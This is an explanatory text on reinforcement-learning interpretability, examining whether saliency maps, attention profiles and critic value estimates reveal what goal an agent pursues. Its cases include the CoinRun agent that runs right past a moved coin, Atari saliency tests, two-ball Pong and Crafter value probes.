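Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that did go after coins. Their proprietary algorithm used pictures from 50 altered levels, without any information about reward, to work out two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right. A person could then choose between them by comparing two pictures. After 100,000 more steps of training on the coin reward, the agent turned back for coins and got them in 71.70 per cent of levels. The standard agent's rate was less than a quarter of the way from the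 blind baseline's rate to this one.

Changing the ordinary training also had a large effect. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin randomly placed in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels. The agents trained at 2 per cent ran past the coin about a third as often as those that had only seen coins at the end of a level, but more of them died or got stuck. One guess is that they learned that running right was not always enough before they learned to reach a coin reliably.

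Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position instead of the proportion of levels, placing it somewhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere in a level, even far outside that range. In recordings of randomly selected runs on the accompanying page *coinrun videos*, the agent with ordinary training dodges monsters, reaches the end and stays there without reward until time runs out. The other agent dodges just as well and gets the coin. Such a network was therefore well able to pursue a coin, but ordinary training did not require it to learn this.

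### Why did the agent ignore the coin?

One explanation is that the coin was only a cue, in the sense used for the cyclist, that the level was nearly over. The actor learned to go right and survive, and the critic learned to predict a reward soon when a coin was on the screen. This explains why the network could have a coin feature with positive attribution while its actor did so little to reach a coin placed elsewhere. It also explains why hiding the coin barely affected the results, since an actor that is going right anyway does not need to detect the coin.

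The agent may instead have failed to recognise the moved coin. In training, every coin was near the end wall and ahead of the agent, so the network could have learned to detect a yellow shape beside a wall. It would then have missed a coin on a platform in the middle of the level. The yellow-brown patch that the critic mistook for a coin was beside a wall, which fits this explanation, but a single frame cannot show that the wall was necessary for the mistake.

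Later work also gives this explanation some support. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether PPO agents in CoinRun could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues investigated and found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. This seems to conflict with the coin feature that the interpretability team found. But the networks were different, and a network can detect an object in an early layer without passing the information on to later ones.

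If the agent failed to recognise the coin, we can infer less about its goal from its behaviour. It would resemble agent B at the glass doors, which wanted the parcel but might follow the flag if it could not recognise a parcel from a distance. Shah and colleagues' agents did not start searching when they reached the wall and found no coin, even though they had a memory. This is only weak evidence that they had no interest in coins, because no training level had ever rewarded searching, and a policy that had only learned to approach coins ahead of it would not necessarily know how to search.

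It is also possible that the agent recognised the coin and was drawn to it, but less strongly than to the right. The slight advantage over the invisible-coin baseline and the lead over the random baseline in the 2023 experiment both fit this explanation. Armstrong and colleagues recorded a scene that is harder to explain, in which their standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible on the ground behind it. The agent had already reached the end, so even a weak preference for the coin should have turned it around, unless it was still drawn to the right at the wall. The scene is not decisive, because the coin was now to the agent's left, where no coin had ever been in training. The agent could have recognised the coin when it was ahead but not when it was behind.

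The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained started turning back for coins after only 100,000 extra steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. This is a little evidence that the network could already recognize coins to some extent, although the extra training may have improved its recognition of coins as well as its interest in them.

### Attribution after the move

The researchers who moved the coin applied the interpretability team's tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. They also repeated the search for features and found no single one that detected coins regardless of their surroundings. Coins appeared in several features, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network seemed sensitive to coins in some way, but the researchers could not tell how, and they called these results inconclusive.

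During one complete run, the critic's estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. A single run is weak evidence, though the gradient maps published by Koch and colleagues show a similar pattern. In both ordinary and altered levels, the end wall strongly affected the critic, while the coin did so only occasionally. Koch and colleagues concluded only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. It therefore seems unlikely that the critic strongly favoured the moved coin while the actor ignored it. A later comparison of the critic's estimates with and without a coin tested this more directly.

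The interpretability team's lead researcher raised several problems with the feature analysis. One was that the network had learned on an older version of CoinRun, which had squares showing the character's speed, while the altered levels came from a newer version without them. The moved coin was therefore not the only change. The missing squares may matter especially for the coin feature, because in the original network that feature also responded strongly to one of them when the character was running right at full speed. This objection applies less to the published network's behaviour, since that network still reached the end of the altered levels.

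Another problem was that the researchers had used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their attribution. The procedure favours features with large attributions, so if the coin feature's attribution had only shrunk, the feature might have been left out and would seem to have vanished. He suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring the same ones in the altered levels.

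He also warned that the patches used to label a feature can make it seem more specific than it is, because they show only its strongest responses. Even if a feature gives coins only a little weight, coins may appear in most of the patches. In the original network, one feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws, although every patch shown for it contained a buzzsaw.

He noted that the coin's attribution could have fallen for two reasons, which correspond to the two factors in the formula. The activation $A(x)$ might be lower, meaning that the early layers responded less to a coin away from the wall, as they would if the network had failed to recognise it. Or the activation might be unchanged but the integral smaller, meaning that the network still detected the coin but the critic gave it less weight in its new surroundings. This could happen if the critic treated the coin as a sign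 of the end only when other signs agreed. He thought both had probably contributed, but the analysis had not measured them separately.

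## How well do maps of attention predict what an agent pursues?

A map of attention is usually weak evidence about an agent's goal. An agent is somewhat more likely to be pursuing an object that the map highlights than one it doesn't, but agents also depend on hazards, landmarks and scenery. When researchers tested explanations based on these maps by altering the game, the explanations often failed. Maps were most predictive in an experiment with two balls in Pong, where agents mostly played the ball they attended to more.

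### Testing the claims that researchers draw from maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and collected 46 claims from 11 of them. Those papers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and also explained the agent's behaviour in 40.

Researchers had tested three of the claims further. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) tested two of their own by changing the game. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent might have memorized positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent kept to the path and left the pellet uneaten. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which suited the triangular formation of enemy ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) inferred that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when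 its oxygen ran low, then watched it play and found that it died mostly of suffocation. All three tests supported the researchers' interpretations, but each interpretation was about something the agent had failed to learn. None of the tests examined whether an agent was trying to reach the object that its map highlighted.

The survey covers only Atari agents, and an untested claim can still be true. Atrey and colleagues therefore tested three claims themselves. They required each claim to name the bright objects, what the agent had supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result, so that an experiment could contradict it. They then changed the state of the game and let the game redraw the picture. Blurring a patch instead creates a picture that no state of the game would produce. Greydanus and colleagues found the same fault with gradients.

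The best-known claim concerns Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. If the player opens a tunnel through the wall, the ball can get above the bricks and destroy them from behind. Several research groups had seen saliency concentrate on the tunnel, which could be taken to mean that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if it does, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks move.

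The saliency did not reliably follow the tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Because the paddle was on the right in the original frame, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. Then they reflected the whole scene, which keeps the ball, paddle and tunnel in the same positions relative to each other. The saliency still did not match the original pattern. They concluded that the tunnel and the saliency had coincided at least partly because of where the tunnel was on the screen.

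This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it does not show that the agent never did. The experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. A network does not automatically treat the left and right sides of the screen alike, so an agent that had always tunnelled on one side could aim well there and badly elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues accordingly conclude only that the hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels. A direct test would move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes into it.

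The other two case studies used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could have been using the score to track its progress along a familiar route rather than pursuing a high score.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly harmed its play. Yet the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in an ordinary game, so the score looked about equally important on the map whether the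 agent was playing well or badly. With maps based on whole objects, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The harm from scrambled numbers fits the bookmark explanation, although unfamiliar numbers might also have disrupted the network in some less specific way.

In the last case study, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as one would expect of an agent that watches for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames and found at best a very weak relationship on the object-based maps. When they moved salient enemies closer or further away, the effect on saliency was close to zero. On maps made by blurring, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but the relationship mostly disappeared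 when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. Distance therefore did not seem to cause the pattern that observers had noticed. The agent may still have avoided its enemies, since it could do so without their saliency varying with distance.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and other methods to test them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives a successful example. The network it studied was a learned reward function, not an agent, and was trained to predict the reward for each step in an environment with a goal block. A saliency map led the researchers to suspect that the network had learned the wrong rule, so they constructed artificial steps to check. When they removed the goal block, the network gave a reward of 1, as if the agent had just reached the goal. When they added many goal blocks, it gave a large negative number. The map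 had correctly marked the goal block as important, but this reward function would have encouraged an agent to seek out an object that destroyed goal blocks.

### What people read from a map

People can often tell from a map which feature an agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues showed participants videos of two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to use the planted hint pixels. When participants saw only the play, 67.7 per cent thought this agent relied mainly on the ball, but when the videos included saliency maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels. However, they were judging what information the agent used, which is easier than judging what it was trying to achieve.

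Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked the harder question. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each on a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each energy pill and +1 for each ghost eaten while it was blue, the state in which Ms. Pac-Man can eat it.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for every time step without losing a life.
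- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every time step alive, so that dying quickly was best.

One hundred participants recruited online then tried to name an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident |
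|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| Text and a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% | 27.7% |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 23.9% |

With 400 answers, chance would often produce a score two percentage points above or below 25 per cent, so the result for saliency maps is indistinguishable from guessing. Participants were still confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers, and those 188 were no more accurate than guesses either.

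For each of the four agents, the answer participants chose most often was wrong. They tended to think that the dot-eater was hunting ghosts, the ghost-hunter was trying to survive, and the agent trying to die was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map can convey a goal only if people and the network agree on which features matter for that goal.

The same features can also matter for all four goals. Agents trying to survive and agents trying to die both need to know where the ghosts are, either to avoid them or to run into them. The ghost-hunter has to reach them while they are blue, and the dot-eater has to get past them. A ghost that is bright on the attention map is therefore compatible with any of these goals, whereas a few seconds of video can show whether the agent is approaching it or avoiding it. This probably explains much of the videos' advantage.

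The study tests what people can read from one map, which may be much less than the map contains. Participants saw maps made by only one method and had no labelled maps from the other agents for comparison. Several found the survey or the explanations confusing, and Towers and colleagues regret not checking throughout that participants were paying attention. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reward used to train the agent, which assumes that the agent had learned to pursue that reward. This seems reasonable for goals as different as surviving and dying, but the study did not verify it separately.

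Towers and colleagues describe two earlier studies with agents trained on different rewards. In one, participants chose which of two agents they thought was better. In the other, they identified the rewards an agent cared about most. Participants in both studies also did poorly while feeling confident. The explanations differed across studies, so the problem extends beyond saliency maps.

### Two balls in Pong

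The strongest evidence for maps comes from comparing many agents under controlled conditions. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues built versions of Pong that looked alike but gave different rewards. They also averaged over 50 pictures, rather than inspecting single maps, to score how much the network depends on each object.

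To compute the score, they start from the network's last hidden layer and keep the neurons that together account for 90 per cent of the output. They then trace each neuron's activity back to the pixels by layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that passes credit backwards through the network. For an object $o$, the score is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in K} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

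where $X$ is the set of pictures and $K$ the set of neurons kept. $R_k(x)$ is neuron $k$'s share of the credit for the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the credit for that neuron's activity that goes to the pixels of object $o$. Expressed as shares of the total, the scores for all the objects form the agent's attention profile.

In every version, the agent gained 1 point for getting the first ball past its opponent and lost 1 for missing it. One version added a second ball that earned nothing. In another, the agent gained 1 point each time it hit the second ball and lost 1 for missing it. The balls started in the middle of the screen and moved towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent had to choose which to go for first.

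Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each version. The agents attended more to the first ball when the second was worthless, and more to the second when hitting it earned points. The two groups' attention profiles scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Twenty agents from each group then took a choice test of 100 trials, in which they could reach either ball but not both. They mostly played the ball that had received more attention.

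Attention worked well as a predictor here. Other methods partly supported the result. Gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps, and maps made by blurring all gave the same order of attention between the balls, though the difference was less distinct.

The attention profile also gave some indication that agents would not ignore the unrewarded ball. Agents trained with it still gave it some attention, and in the choice test they sometimes played it. Someone who knew only the reward would have expected them to ignore it.

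It is less clear why the agents played the second ball. Beylier and colleagues regard this as an unintended strategy, but the agents may have mistaken the second ball for the first. The training software converted each frame to greyscale before the agent saw it. The usual conversion gives the white ball a brightness of about 236 out of 255 and the yellow one about 226, so the two would have looked nearly the same. They also bounced in the same way in that version.

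Beylier and colleagues report that swapping the colours did not change the agents' preferences. Their detailed results cover the attention profiles of newly trained agents, 20 per version, not which balls those agents played. Those profiles did follow the reward when the colours were swapped. But if the colours were so similar in greyscale, the swap changed little of what the agents saw and is a weaker test than it sounds.

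Playing a ball is also not quite the same as having it as a goal. Contact with the second ball may have been the target for agents rewarded for hitting it. The other agents hit the first ball to get it past the opponent and avoid a penalty. The profile and the choice test give the same answer about which ball an agent will go to, but neither shows why it goes there.

### Reliance without aim

In the same research, attention varied widely between agents trained on the same reward. Beylier and colleagues used four standard algorithms to train agents on Breakout, where agents earn points by breaking bricks. Agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, which learn to estimate the value of each action and repeatedly reuse stored experiences, gave about 60 per cent of their attention to the bricks. Agents trained with A2C or PPO gave only about 20 per cent. Despite attending less to the bricks, the A2C and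 PPO agents scored about 400, compared with about 200 for the DQN agents.

Attention predicted well what would make an agent fail. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the wall and score display had no measurable effect on any agent. This is good evidence that the DQN agents relied on the appearance of the bricks, but it is not evidence that they wanted bricks more than the other agents did. An agent that used the bricks only to judge where the ball would bounce could fail in the same way.

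Part of the difference came from the size of the replay buffer, where DQN stores past experiences. This training setting has no obvious connection with goals. DQN agents with a small buffer gave the bricks about 25 per cent of their attention, and those with a large buffer gave them about 60 per cent. The agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was smaller for QR-DQN, so buffer size cannot be the whole explanation.

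In the custom Pong game, doubling the size of the ball gave it a substantially larger share of the attention even in an untrained network. Such a network pursues no goal, so its attention profile reflects the picture and the method of measurement. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that size affects the profiles partly through the measurement and partly through real changes in strategy, and that their experiments cannot fully separate the two. They recommend complementary analyses, such as altering the environment, to test hypotheses formed using saliency methods.

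An agent can also pursue a target that receives little attention. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm, driven by 26 muscles, to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched the colour on a screen. The buttons stayed in fixed places, and the agents depended more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision, which the researchers compare to muscle memory. Once the screen had shown which button to press, the agent had little need to see the button itself. The agent in the corridor could likewise reach a parcel without locating it in the picture.

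The researchers trained other agents on the same task, pressing the matching button, but with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimetres. These agents gave the buttons significantly more attention. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was statistically inconclusive. The agents that gave the buttons more attention also performed far worse at the task.

### Saliency as evidence

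These findings are compatible if saliency is treated as evidence that shifts a probability. Suppose that an agent's goal is attached to one of five features on the screen and that nothing yet favours any of them. Suppose also that a feature is salient 90 per cent of the time if it is the goal, and 60 per cent of the time if it is not, because agents depend on so many other things. These numbers are invented, but they allow the calculation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a salient feature is the goal is

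$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{salient}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

The map has raised the probability from 20 to 27 per cent. If the feature is not salient, the probability is

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{not salient}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.02}{0.34} \approx 0.06$$

In this example, a dark feature is more informative than a bright one. That depends on goal features almost always being salient, which the arm with fixed buttons gives us reason to doubt. If goal features were salient only 70 per cent of the time, a bright feature would have about a 23 per cent probability of being the goal and a dark one about 16 per cent, so the map would be little help in identifying the goal.

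The calculation so far considers one feature at a time. An observer who looks at all five can do better, because the goal is less likely to be a given bright feature if the others are bright too. With the original rates, and assuming that each feature's saliency is independent of the others once the goal is fixed, the probabilities are:

| Number of salient features out of five | Probability that a particular salient one is the goal |
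|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 20% |

An average of 3.3 features would be salient, so most maps would fall in the lower half of the table. A map with a single bright object is much better evidence, but it is unusual under these assumptions, and even then the goal would be something else in four cases out of ten.

More maps of the same agent do not necessarily help. If a feature is bright in one frame, the odds that it is the goal rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Treating ten such frames as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and give a probability of about 94 per cent. But if a feature is bright because it is a landmark, it is likely to be bright in all ten frames for the same reason. Frames from varied situations are better evidence, though biases in the network and the mapping method still affect all of them.

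Better estimates of the two rates would require many agents whose goals were known independently. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that the field lacks such ground truth for trained networks, and point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only when they had planted the feature themselves. In response, Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console so that every step of its computation is known and gradients can pass through it. Researchers can use it to check whether an attribution method finds the true causes of what appears on the screen, but they can't use it to estimate the two rates, because a console has no goal.

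Attention is more informative when there are few candidate goals. In Pong with two balls, if the only question is which ball an agent will play, each starts with a probability of 50 per cent. The balls are similar in size, speed and brightness, so those properties cannot explain much of a difference in attention. If the preferred ball gets more attention nine times out of ten, then seeing which ball gets more attention raises that ball's probability to 90 per cent. The participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study had a harder task, because they had to choose among four goals and the picture was full of objects that mattered for several of them.

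Attention maps also predict the goal better when few other features are salient. If other features were salient 10 per cent of the time instead of 60, a salient feature among five candidates would have about a 69 per cent chance of being the goal, before considering whether the other four were salient. Researchers can get closer to that lower rate by comparing agents trained on different rewards in scenes that look the same. A large or conspicuous object will be bright on both agents' maps, so its brightness will largely cancel out, and what remains is more likely to be connected with the reward. The agents must also use the same algorithm and settings, since the Breakout agents' profiles differed widely even though their rewards were the same.

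However, comparing agents' maps cannot show which of two features an agent pursues if those features always occur together in training. Suppose a researcher trained two agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and rewarded one for getting the coin and the other for reaching that end. Both could learn the same policy and have identical maps.

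## What does an agent's value estimate reveal about its goal?

An agent's value estimate reveals how much reward its critic predicts. This is evidence about the agent's goal only if an observer also knows how the agent uses the prediction. If the estimate rises when a coin appears, the critic has learned to predict more reward in situations with a coin. That does not by itself show that the agent values the coin, though the two are easy to confuse because the value function grades situations as better or worse.

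### A forecast of reward

In terms of the return $G_t$, the discounted sum of future rewards, the value function is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \pi\right]$$

The critic's output $\hat V$ is an estimate of this quantity. Training adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between its estimates and targets $G_t$ computed from the rewards that followed, averaged over a batch $B$ of observations:

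$$\ell_V = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{o_t \in B} \left(\hat V(o_t) - G_t\right)^2$$

The training targets for an agent's value estimate depend on the reward the training process gives and on what the current policy does. The agent's goal affects these targets only through the agent's behaviour.

In the example with the two doors, agent A steers towards the flag and agent B steers towards the parcel. Suppose that training gives both agents a reward of 1 for getting the parcel. While the doors are closed, both get it 95 per cent of the time. Without discounting, the value of seeing the flag is 0.95 for both, so two perfect critics would give identical estimates for agents with different goals.

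When the doors are glass and the flag and parcel are at different doors, the agents' true values differ. A gets the parcel only 5 per cent of the time, so its value is 0.05, while B's is still 0.95. But a critic trained only with closed doors never learned to predict this difference, so its estimates may be wrong. An observer could measure the true value by letting the agent play, but that would test the agent's behaviour without using the critic.

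### Why a feature can raise the estimate

In a maze without randomness, where only one goal pays a reward of 1, the highest achievable value of a state is $\gamma^d$, with $d$ the shortest distance to the goal, as *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a parcel five steps away, that is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If the agent has only an even chance of getting the parcel, the value is half as much, about 0.30. Three very different features could produce the same rise from 0.30 to 0.59:

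| Feature | Estimate without it | Estimate with it | Reason for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parcel in plain view | 0.30 | 0.59 | The agent heads for parcels, and without this one it has an even chance of finding another just as close |
| A flag on the wall | 0.30 | 0.59 | Rooms with a flag always have a parcel behind a curtain, and other rooms have one half the time |
| A bridge over a ditch | 0.30 | 0.59 | The parcel is on the far side, and without the bridge the agent falls in half the time |

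The agent seeks the parcel, while the flag only signals that success is near and the bridge makes success easier. Comparing the agent's value estimate with the reward it then earns would distinguish some of these cases. If a tester removes the flag but leaves the parcel, and the agent looks behind the curtain anyway, it still earns a reward of 0.59, so only the estimate has fallen. Removing the bridge lowers both the estimate and the reward, but so does removing the parcel, so this comparison does not distinguish a means from a goal.

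### Adding or removing one feature

A good way to measure what a feature contributes to the estimate is to hold the rest of the scene fixed, add or remove that feature, and subtract:

$$\Delta_f(s) = \hat V(s \text{ with } f) - \hat V(s \text{ without } f)$$

Unlike a saliency map, this difference keeps its sign and measures the effect of the whole object rather than of a small change in its pixels. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used the method on a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game has 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, 0.1 for each point of health it gains, and −0.1 for each point it loses. The agent receives symbols instead of pixels, so the researchers could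 change single entries exactly.

Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent first collected a diamond, and made four versions of each by keeping or removing the pickaxe and by keeping the diamonds or replacing them with stone. In 95.61 per cent of the states, the critic's value estimate was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. They take this as strong evidence that the critic had learned when a diamond is collectable, but a critic that added one bonus for diamonds and another for pickaxes would produce the same result. A sharper test would check whether the diamond raises the estimate more when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. Naderi and colleagues also acknowledge that stone is not a neutral replacement, because the agent can mine it.

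They did make that sharper comparison for water. Removing the visible water usually made the most difference when the agent was low on both health and water. The full predicted pattern held in 82.25 per cent of 9,473 states. A tester who tried the probe only on agents with plenty of health and water could therefore wrongly conclude that water hardly mattered.

Another of their results suggests that the value estimate does not measure what the agent wants. They took one early and one late observation from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped the inventories. In 89.06 per cent of these pairs, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes, even though the agent works to get the tools and materials in that inventory. This is probably because each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent has no memory, so a full inventory is a sign that most of the reward has already been collected.

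All these percentages describe states from a single trained agent, so they do not show how often other agents would learn the same patterns.

### The CoinRun critic with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun. They compared the critic's average value estimate on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin visible. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

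The most telling result comes from the end of the level, where the critic's value estimate was about as high without the coin as with it. Only reaching the coin gives a reward, so the estimate should have been lower when the end wall appeared without a coin beside it. In the middle of a level, where the estimate was lower and had room to rise, a coin did not raise it either. The critic would behave this way if it had learned to predict reward from the wall alone during training, when the coin and the wall always appeared together. The interpretability team's finding that coins usually received positive attribution in ordinary levels concerned a different network, so the two results need not conflict.

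The comparison used averages, which can hide effects in opposite directions. If the coin raised the estimate in half of the images and lowered it equally in the other half, the average difference would be zero even though the critic responded to the coin in every image. Also reporting the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, would reveal this. But this response would not be a general preference for states with coins.

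### How a map can mark a coin that makes no difference

Langosco and colleagues' gradient maps of the critic marked the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they did mark the coin in some pictures. This can happen even if removing the coin would barely change the critic's value estimate, partly because the researchers divided each map by its own largest value. The strongest pixel therefore always had the same strength, and a map with steepest slopes of 0.004 and 0.002 would look the same as one with slopes of 4 and 2. The maps show which parts of a picture matter more than others, but not whether any of them matters much.

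A gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change, and removing an object is a large one. Suppose that $x$ is how visible the coin is, from 0 when it is absent to 1 when it is fully drawn, and that the critic's estimate is

$$\hat V(x) = 0.5 + 0.4\,x(1 - x)$$

The estimate is 0.5 with or without the coin, so removing the coin does not change it. But the slope at $x = 1$ is −0.4, so a map of absolute slopes would clearly mark the coin. The critic in this example responds to a half-faded coin, which the game never displays.

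Slopes of opposite sign can cancel as well. If brightening a coin's rim raises the estimate and brightening its centre lowers it by the same amount, both areas stand out on a map of absolute values, even though the coin as a whole may contribute nothing. Langosco and colleagues used absolute values because they found the signs hard to interpret. Buzzsaws, for instance, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The comparison of images with and without coins gives better evidence than the maps do about whether a coin raises the critic's reward estimate.

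### Through the wall

The critic's high estimates at the end of a level suggest that the agent's goal might be to reach the end wall. Behaviour in ordinary levels cannot distinguish this goal from that of moving right, because the wall stops the agent in the same place either way. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues recorded jumping against the wall could have had either goal.

Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode they plotted, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. If the agent had been steering towards the states with the highest value estimates, it should have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If those cases were independent, the agent is unlikely to stop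 at the wall more than about 2.6 per cent of the time.

The coin did not affect the critic's value estimates and mostly did not affect the agent's route, so the estimates were a good guide to the agent's behaviour towards the coin. They were a bad guide to its behaviour at the wall. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor as pursuing "move right" and the critic as having a different proxy goal, "move to the wall". This description fits the actor better than the critic, which takes no actions and so cannot steer towards anything. The peak in the critic's estimates is more naturally read as a mistaken prediction of reward at the place where rewards used to come.

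The agent could have been aiming for the wall but never learned to stop, because in training the wall or the end of the episode always stopped it. Such an agent might overshoot, but it would also have to keep going every time instead of turning back. This is possible for a network that had never needed to return to a wall. The experiment is stronger evidence against a robust goal of being at the wall than for a robust goal of being further right. Heading right could also be closer to a fixed habit than to a preference for any place.

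### Why the actor and the critic can disagree

In the network that Langosco and colleagues trained, the actor and the critic were separate output branches on top of shared layers. The agent drew each action from the actor's probabilities without using the critic's value estimate, so deleting the critic after training would not have changed the agent's behavior.

The critic matters only during training, as the baseline for the actor's updates. In PPO the basic quantity is

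$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

and the algorithm combines these differences over several steps into an estimate of the action's advantage. Suppose that the critic's estimate is 0.95 at the wall and 0.70 beyond it. With a discount factor of 0.999 and no reward, stepping through gives $\delta = 0.999 \times 0.70 - 0.95 \approx -0.25$. During training, that negative number would push the actor away from stepping through. But in training the agent never got past the wall, so the actor never received this correction. In the test the weights were frozen, and the drop in the estimate had no effect on the agent.

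The actor and the critic also need to learn different things. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the opening scenes of two levels of the game Ninja. The layouts are equivalent and the right move is the same in both, but a standard agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. At a discount factor of 0.999, the reward of 10 for finishing is worth about 9.76 at the start of the short level and 9.51 at the start of the long one. The critic can predict both values correctly only by using something specific to each level. The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background, and a PPO agent trained on 200 levels gave the short one a higher value. Raileanu and Fergus suggest that the critic can learn to associate black with more reward. A value probe could then show that a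 black background raises the estimate, although the agent cannot change the background and has no use for it.

When the actor and critic have separate networks, they specialise in different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues measured this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using PPO on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun and Ninja. Compared with a shared representation, the critic's own representation carried 35 per cent more information about which level the agent was in and 48 per cent less about which action it had taken between two observations. The actor's carried 20 per cent less information about the level and 23 per cent more about the action. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the actor and critic shared their early layers, so sharing most of a network evidently does not force the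 two outputs to agree.

### Agents that act on their estimates

Some agents do choose actions by comparing value estimates. A DQN agent learns a separate estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and outside of occasional random exploration it takes the action with the highest estimate. For such an agent, a feature that changes the estimates can change what it does directly. But only the differences between actions matter. Suppose that a coin appears to the agent's left:

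| Situation | $Q$ for left | $Q$ for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin | 0.50 | 0.60 | Right |
| The coin raises both estimates by 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Right |
| The coin raises only the estimate for left by 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Left |

If the coin raises the estimate for every action equally, the agent forecasts more reward but behaves as before. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this distinction into a DQN-style network. One stream of layers estimates the value $V(s)$ of the situation, and another estimates the advantage of each action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The agent needs only the second stream to choose an action. In their examples from the racing game Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score, while the advantage stream was sensitive to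 little on the screen until a car was directly in front. A tester looking for a DQN agent's goal should therefore measure how a feature changes the differences between the agent's action estimates, not just their general level.

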